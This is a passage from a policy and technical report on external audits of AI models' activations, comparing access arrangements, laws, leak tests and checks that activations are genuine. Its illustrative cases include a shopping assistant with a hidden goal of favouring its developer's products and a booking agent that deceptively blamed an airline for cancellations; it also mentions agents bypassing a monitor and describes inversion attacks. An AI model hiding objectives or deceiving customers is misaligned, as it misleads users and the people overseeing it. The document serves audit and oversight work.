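The argument for working on site is that remote access makes sensitive systems reachable from the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation and that leaked keys can remain valid for months. The danger is greater when an interface exposes activations or weights. On site, the developer owns the laptop, controls the network and can revoke the auditor's badge.

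This argument is convincing if the alternative is an auditor at home with a password that opens every layer. It is much weaker against a remote interface that returns only a probe's accuracy, rounded to a whole percentage. Someone who steals the password to that interface learns very little, while an embedded assessor may see complete conversations. Nobody appears to have measured how often either arrangement leaks information.

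A ban on copying files protects weights and raw activations well, because nobody can memorise a model's weights or even the activations for one short prompt. It is less effective for short facts that anyone can remember, such as that a named person has cancer or that a model has 80 layers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessors will come across more proprietary information than remote ones, some of it by accident, in overheard conversations or on a colleague's screen.

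For users, it makes little difference where the auditor works, because a stranger may read their private conversations either way. On-site work only reduces the risk that those conversations spread further, so the developer should still redact them, average over them or avoid using them wherever the audit allows.

Keeping activations on a developer's servers avoids creating another copy, but the safety of the original still depends on the developer's own security. According to EconoTimes, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had found the systems of Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to state hackers.

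On-site work can protect the auditor's secrets less well than an enclave does. An auditor who types test questions into a company laptop, or loads a new probe onto it, reveals them to the company. The two methods work well together because the auditor can examine ordinary activations on site and run the secret questions in an enclave.

Unlike enclaves and remote interfaces, on-site work lets the auditor compare the audited model with the systems around it. An enclave can prove which program ran, but it can't show that the company's agents bypass its monitor when a label changes. Charnock and colleagues write that a copy of the developer's environment built for remote auditors goes out of date quickly and is hard to verify.

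### Independence and the number of auditors

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Independence is a concern in OpenAI's pilots because OpenAI chose the organisations, approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is only partly apt. The US banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. They too spend years among the people they inspect. But they are public officials with a legal right to be there, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

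Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator may still worry that it won't be invited back if it publishes a harsh report. Apollo and Transluce have so far been willing to criticize OpenAI publicly, and both described the shortcomings of its terms before publishing any results. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the two are equally frank about their findings, because they won't see what the evaluators leave out.

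Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors so that they don't grow too close to the developer's staff. But rotation increases the number of people who know the developer's secrets, and few people are qualified to do the work. They also suggest having colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings, which has fewer drawbacks. These reviewers could work from probe scores and aggregate results, without seeing the activations.

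Embedding six assessors at one company also means they can't test other companies' models. Apollo Research responds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is a strong reason to embed some assessors, but outside assessors are still useful because many questions concern the finished model, and some, such as those about fairness, need little more than its outputs.

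Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the results have little influence on development decisions. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for responding to auditors' findings, and they want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. METR's public report on its March pilot described no formal process of this kind, though Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

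### What the law requires

An auditor whom a developer hires or invites usually gets activations only if the developer agrees. The strongest legal power of access belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers have applied since August 2026. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

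The article doesn't mention activations, but its wording seems to allow a request for them, particularly if the Commission could explain why outputs weren't enough. Article 78 requires confidentiality of the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it. These requirements are close to the advice for private audits, but they are binding.

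The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions apply, for example, if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Evaluators should get the access that their tests require, which can include activations. An evaluator who wants activations therefore has to explain why a particular test needs them.

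In the United States, the main duties come from state law. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Starting in 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. This audit covers the company's conduct, so the auditor may need only documents and interviews. The auditor could also need access to activations if the company relies on a probe as a safeguard and the auditor has to check that the probe works.

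California's SB 53 is weaker in this respect. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this doesn't give the state access to a model. Even the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the law's duty to report incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the duty covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", which centre on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

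Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. OpenAI describes its embedded pilots as part of meeting those commitments. The reported commitments set a deadline for hiring auditors, but each company's contract determines whether those auditors see any activations.

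The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026.

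| Law, commitment or proposal | Who examines the model or company | Whether it reaches activations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | Probably, though the article doesn't name them |
| EU code of practice | Independent external evaluators | If a test requires them |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Only if checking compliance requires them |
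| California SB 53 | Nobody from outside; the state receives summaries | No |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the company hires | Depends on the contract |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | Depends on the evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Likely, if they get the access that in-house researchers have |

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until it or a similar law takes effect, a US auditor who wants activations will have to negotiate for them.

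## Choosing an arrangement and testing it for leaks

The law mostly lets developers and auditors settle access by contract, so they have to choose an arrangement themselves. The table compares the options for an audit that uses some real user conversations. If the auditor writes every prompt, the audit doesn't put user data at risk.

| Arrangement | What the user risks | What the developer risks | What the auditor risks | Methods still possible | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
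|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed-over activations | Inversion, even years later | Exposure of the design, and of weights if the file holds a linear layer's inputs and outputs | A false or incomplete file; theft of the file | Probes, sparse autoencoders; no steering | Little computing, long-term security | Ready |
| Remote analysis | Text hidden in small results | Harmless queries that add up | The developer sees prompts and code | Most, if the interface allows them | Engineers and reviewers | Capture tools ready, export checks little tested |
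| Enclave | Whatever the approved program releases | The same, plus attacks on the hardware | Attacks on the hardware | Whatever both sides approve beforehand | A third slower with capture in one test, plus legal and code review | Tried on a closed model for outputs only |
| Encrypted computation | Scores that reveal too much | Probes it can't inspect | False inputs, unless a proof rules them out | Linear probes | Small for a probe, enormous for a whole model | Research |
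| On-site work | Strangers read the conversations | Visitors remember secrets | The developer sees the tests and may redact findings | All, if the contract allows them | Weeks of skilled people's time | In use, rarely with activations |

The choice depends mostly on whose text the model processes and whether the auditor can specify the computation in advance. An enclave suits a fixed computation on sensitive text. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs either remote access to run their own code or on-site access at the developer's offices.

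Handing over a file of users' activations is hard to justify, because nobody can take it back and its safety depends on the auditor's security. METR (2026) reported two near-misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

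Encrypted computation and proofs are the furthest from being practical for large models. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running Llama 2 70B once with a proof took 13.9 hours, nearly all of that spent running the model in whole-number arithmetic. The proof covered only five of the computation's 163 parts. If those five were chosen at random and one of the 163 parts were wrong, the check would miss the error 97% of the time.

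### Three audits, from request to report

All numbers in these cases are illustrative. The model again has 80 layers of width 8,192.

| | Hidden objectives | Misuse probe | Incident inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 40 and 60 | The one the developer's probe reads | Every eighth |
| Data | 5,000 prompts by the auditor | A million live conversations, one per user, plus 500 planted ones | 240 conversations from the incident, 240 others |
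| Place of analysis | Developer's servers, on a copy of the model without customers | An enclave beside the live service | Developer's offices |
| Permitted exports | Replies, feature labels, steering results | Two noisy counts, and the result for the planted conversations | Findings and counts, no quotations |
| Retention | Developer keeps the model version and activations for a year | Enclave deletes activations after scoring | A third party holds the notes until any dispute ends |
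| Main remaining risk | The developer trains the next model on the prompts | Real misuse differs from the planted kind | Two outsiders know what users wrote |

**Hidden objectives.** An auditor suspects that a shopping assistant has learned to favour its developer's own products. Nobody knows how the model would represent such a goal, so the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's layer 40 activations for 500 million tokens of public text. Those activations would fill 8.2 terabytes, which is one reason to work on the developer's servers. Raw lists of features overwhelmed the agents in *AuditBench*, so the auditor keeps only features that respond more to the developer's products than to a rival's in the same sentence.

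Suppose 30 features remain, and steering one of them raises the share of replies that recommend the developer's product from 22% to 47%. That feature can influence recommendations, but it may not do so in ordinary use. The auditor therefore asks 1,000 ordinary questions twice, once with the product's real brand name and once with an invented one. The model recommends the product in 22% of replies with the real name and 12% with the invented one, a gap about six times the sampling error. Anyone with a customer account can repeat this comparison, so removing the layer number from the report weakens the evidence little.

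Suppose a developer relies on a probe to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in live traffic, and an auditor has to check how well it works. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse, and the probe flags 86% of misuse and 0.5% of harmless conversations, then in a million conversations it flags 860 real cases and 4,995 harmless ones, and misses 140. The misses are hard to measure because a random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain one only about a quarter of the time. Having a language model read every conversation wouldn't solve this, since a model that misjudged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would report about 1,000 false misses alongside the 140 real ones.

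The auditor therefore writes 500 misuse conversations and sends them through ordinary customer accounts on the app, the API and the coding agent. The developer has agreed to the test but doesn't know which accounts the auditor is using. The auditor publishes a hash of the list beforehand so that neither side can change it later. If the probe flags 430 of the 500 conversations, it catches 86%, give or take three percentage points. The test also checks whether conversations reach the probe at all, so it could expose a gap like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

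The only numbers taken from users' conversations are how many the probe flagged and how many of those an open model in the enclave classified as misuse. Differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each count adds noise with a standard deviation of about three conversations, which is very small compared with 860.

Suppose investigators are looking into an incident in which a travel company's booking agent, built on the model, cancelled customers' trips and blamed the airline. They need the conversations themselves. They also need to act quickly, because a developer normally saves text rather than activations and can recompute the activations only while it still has the exact model version, system prompt and booking records. The investigators' first request is that the developer preserve all of these.

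After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The travel inquiry could spend five days establishing what happened and how many people it affected, then six weeks investigating the cause.

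Two named investigators read the 240 incident conversations, so withholding layers from the investigators would not protect those users. The other 240 users had no part in the incident, and the developer removes their personal details. It must redact the incident conversations in the same way before anyone compares activations, or a probe could learn to detect the redaction.

A lie-detection probe scores high where the agent blames the airline, which suggests that the model had not simply misread a booking record. The investigators then recreate 100 bookings with invented customers. The agent repeats the false excuse in 37 of them, but in only four after the investigators delete an instruction never to admit a fault. The published report can use the invented bookings as evidence. The developer's selection of the 240 conversations is a weakness, so the investigators should compare them with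 the travel company's own complaints.

### Attacking a sample export

Before the first release, someone who did not design the protection should try to break it using a sample export. The sample should have exactly the same form as the real export, including any rounding or noise. It should be made from conversations that volunteers wrote to match real users' messages in length, language and subject, so that a successful attack doesn't expose any real user's data.

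*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a suitably strong attacker, who has the protected activations, the weights of every layer the server runs and full knowledge of the protection, and can train new inverters. The leak test should also give the attacker the model's remaining weights. Most auditors will have less access, but weights can leak after the activations have been handed over. If the contract lets the auditor choose among several layers, the tester should attack all of them and use the result from the one that reveals the most.

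The attack used for testing has to suit the export. SipIt is the attack to test against if the file holds every position of a layer, while averages call for a trained inverter and a list of likely guesses. The attack's settings also affect how much it recovers. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 35% of ten-token prompts with their fastest settings and 97.5% with their most thorough. Dong and colleagues found that their trained inverter worked best on an 8B model when they cut the inverter's training texts at 256 tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same limit gave a token F1 of 56 on mental health questions, while a limit of 512 gave 91, so a tester who reused the 8B model's settings would have badly underestimated the leak.

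The tester must also know how the protection works. Bell's best-looking noise failed against an attacker who knew its shape, and Bell calls testing without that knowledge a "weak-attacker mirage".

A pass mark based on average recovery can hide the complete loss of one person's privacy. If an attack recovers all of one conversation and nothing from 999 others, the average recovery is only 0.1%. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that fully exposes one person and protects everyone else. This defence scores better as the test includes more people. The paper studies whether attackers can tell which images a classifier was trained on, rather than what activations leak, but the same argument applies. By adapting attacks to five published defences and focusing on the most vulnerable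 images, it found about ten times as much leakage as the usual kind of evaluation.

The pass mark should therefore apply to each conversation. If $r_i(A)$ is the share of sensitive details in conversation $i$ that attack $A$ recovers, the export passes only if

$$\max_i \max_A r_i(A) \le \tau.$$

Counting recovered details measures a leak better than counting recovered tokens. Recovering only "cancer" from "My doctor thinks I have cancer" does nearly all of the harm, even though it is just one token in six. For health data, $\tau$ should be zero.

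Even if no attack succeeds on $n$ randomly chosen conversations, the rate of recoverable conversations could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests with no successful attack, up to about 30 conversations in a release of 10,000 could be recoverable. Aerni and colleagues deal with rare vulnerable cases by planting "canaries", records made to resemble the most vulnerable ones. For activations, canaries might be short messages or messages that repeat an unusual name.

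Planted markers also help the tester distinguish recovered text from good guesses. If an inverter outputs "diabetes", the word may have come from the activations or from a guess at a common illness. The tester can instead insert an invented name into each of 100 conversations, choosing each name at random from a list of 1,024. An attacker who learns nothing from the export would average about 0.1 correct names per test and would get two or more right in fewer than 1 in 200 tests, so two correct names are good evidence of a leak.

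For remote analysis, the tester should check whether small queries can be combined to leak protected information. Using the real interface, at least two accounts and the whole audit's allowance, the tester should try to identify a planted name from counts over overlapping groups, probe scores or unneeded digits in permitted results. The tester should also try combining requests for a linear layer's input and output. If any of these attempts works, reducing the exports is a better remedy than adding noise.

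An arrangement that passes a leak test may fail against a later attack. *DeepInvert* (Huang, 2026) recovered 73.5% of tokens from text representations protected by ObfusLM, a defence published in 2025, while the best earlier attack had recovered 26.2%. Under remote access, a developer can respond to a stronger attack by closing the interface, but a file that has already been exported remains exposed to any future attack. The developer should repeat the test before each new kind of export and whenever a stronger attack appears.

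### Checking that the activations are genuine

The auditor has tests to run as well, because a developer can pass every leak test by supplying harmless activations from the wrong model.

A search may find nothing only because the capture code copied the wrong layer. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which checks models for a different fault, accepts a clean result only if a known positive shows up on the same loaded model. An auditor can follow this rule by giving the audited model a secret goal in its system prompt and checking that the tools find it. Training a goal into a copy of the model is a more realistic test, but the copy is a different model, so finding the goal there doesn't show that the capture worked on the audited one. Finding planted goals also doesn't show that the tools would find other kinds of goals.

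The easiest check is to run the same prompt twice, but the results can differ even when the developer is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different replies, even though the model always chose the most likely token. The auditor first has to measure this normal variation. Repeating prompts can expose a developer who substitutes false activations carelessly, but not one who returns the same false activations every time.

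**Recomputed samples.** A stronger check is to compute some of the activations again on a trusted machine. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the developer multiplies each activation $a$ by an agreed random matrix $P$ and records the short result as a fingerprint. The checker runs the same text through the reference model, gets $\hat a$, and measures

$$d = \left\| Pa - P\hat a \right\|.$$

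If the distances are larger than those between honest runs, something about the model or its settings has changed. Two tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when weights had been rounded to four bits. Detecting a subtler change, rounding the key-value cache of a mixture-of-experts model, took up to 20 tokens. But on that model, replies from a different, honest inference program deviated about as much as those from the rounded cache, so a tolerance wide enough to accept that program would also hide the rounding.

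The auditor of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so they can't recompute its activations themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the developer record and hash the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and that an enclave later load one block and recompute it. The auditor should choose the block after the developer has committed to the hashes.

Matching activations don't prove that the conversation took place. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider can write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues note that cheating this way saves no money, because the provider has to run the real model anyway. That removes the motive for a company cutting costs, but a developer hiding a damaging finding would still pay for the extra run.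 Karvonen and colleagues' other method checks the reply itself. If both sides know the random seed the service used to pick tokens, more than 98% of the tokens in an honestly generated reply match the checker's prediction, but this doesn't show that a real user wrote the prompt.

**The deployed model.** Attestation can show that the audited weights are the ones serving users, if the audit and the public service both run in enclaves and the hardware is sound. Without it, the auditor must compare the public service with the audited model from the outside. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing tests of this kind either flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It proposes a test that limits false accusations under every permitted configuration. For closed models, the test uses the developer's own service as the reference for honest behaviour,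 which is reasonable when checking a reseller but circular when checking the developer. A provider may also swap the model in only some sessions, so the auditor should spread checks over many accounts and days.

Attestation can't reveal whether the developer left out conversations, but the auditor can test for this by sending some as an ordinary customer and checking whether they appear in the data. If the auditor sends 60 and the developer drops 5% of all conversations at random, the chance that all 60 remain is less than 5%. A developer with something to hide would drop the worst conversations, so the test conversations have to look embarrassing.

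When a developer reports a rate instead of handing over data, the auditor can check it with relatively little work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer's number of evaluations grows with $1/g^2$ and the auditor's only with $1/g$, where $g$ is the size of error the check must detect. Leaving constants aside, catching an error of one percentage point would take 10,000 evaluations by the developer and 100 by the auditor. An agreed program generates the test cases, which prevents the developer from picking easy ones but also means the protocol can't check a rate for live users.

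### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Results that nobody can reproduce are an early sign of a problem. Small numerical differences are normal, but if a probe flags 312 replies on Monday and 190 on Thursday from the same conversations, the likely cause is a changed model, changed data or a fault in the capture code. The auditor can identify the cause only if the audited version is still available, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to that version even after an update replaces it. Tests that could not run also belong in the report. *The Mask Is Not the Model* lists every model its authors tried and failed to audit, because leaving those out would exaggerate the coverage.

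Any refusal of an auditor's request should come with a reason that someone can check. A neutral engineer could confirm that a request would pair a linear layer's input with its output, but couldn't check a reason given only as "security." One unexplained refusal may be due to haste, but auditors should report a run of them around the same layer or the same week of traffic, with dates. Slow answers can have the same effect as refusals when access lasts only 20 days.

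If no planted marker has ever triggered an export check and no reviewer has ever rejected a query, the safeguards may not be working.

Redactions become a problem when readers can no longer tell what a conclusion rests on. METR (2026) had the unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and it judged the redactions by criteria including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. Outside readers can't do that, so the terms of publication matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and that Anthropic made no redactions.

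The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The published review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but it also called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the auditor in an activation audit can't disclose redactions and their effect on the findings, outsiders can't tell whether a report shows no problems because the auditor found none or because the company removed them.
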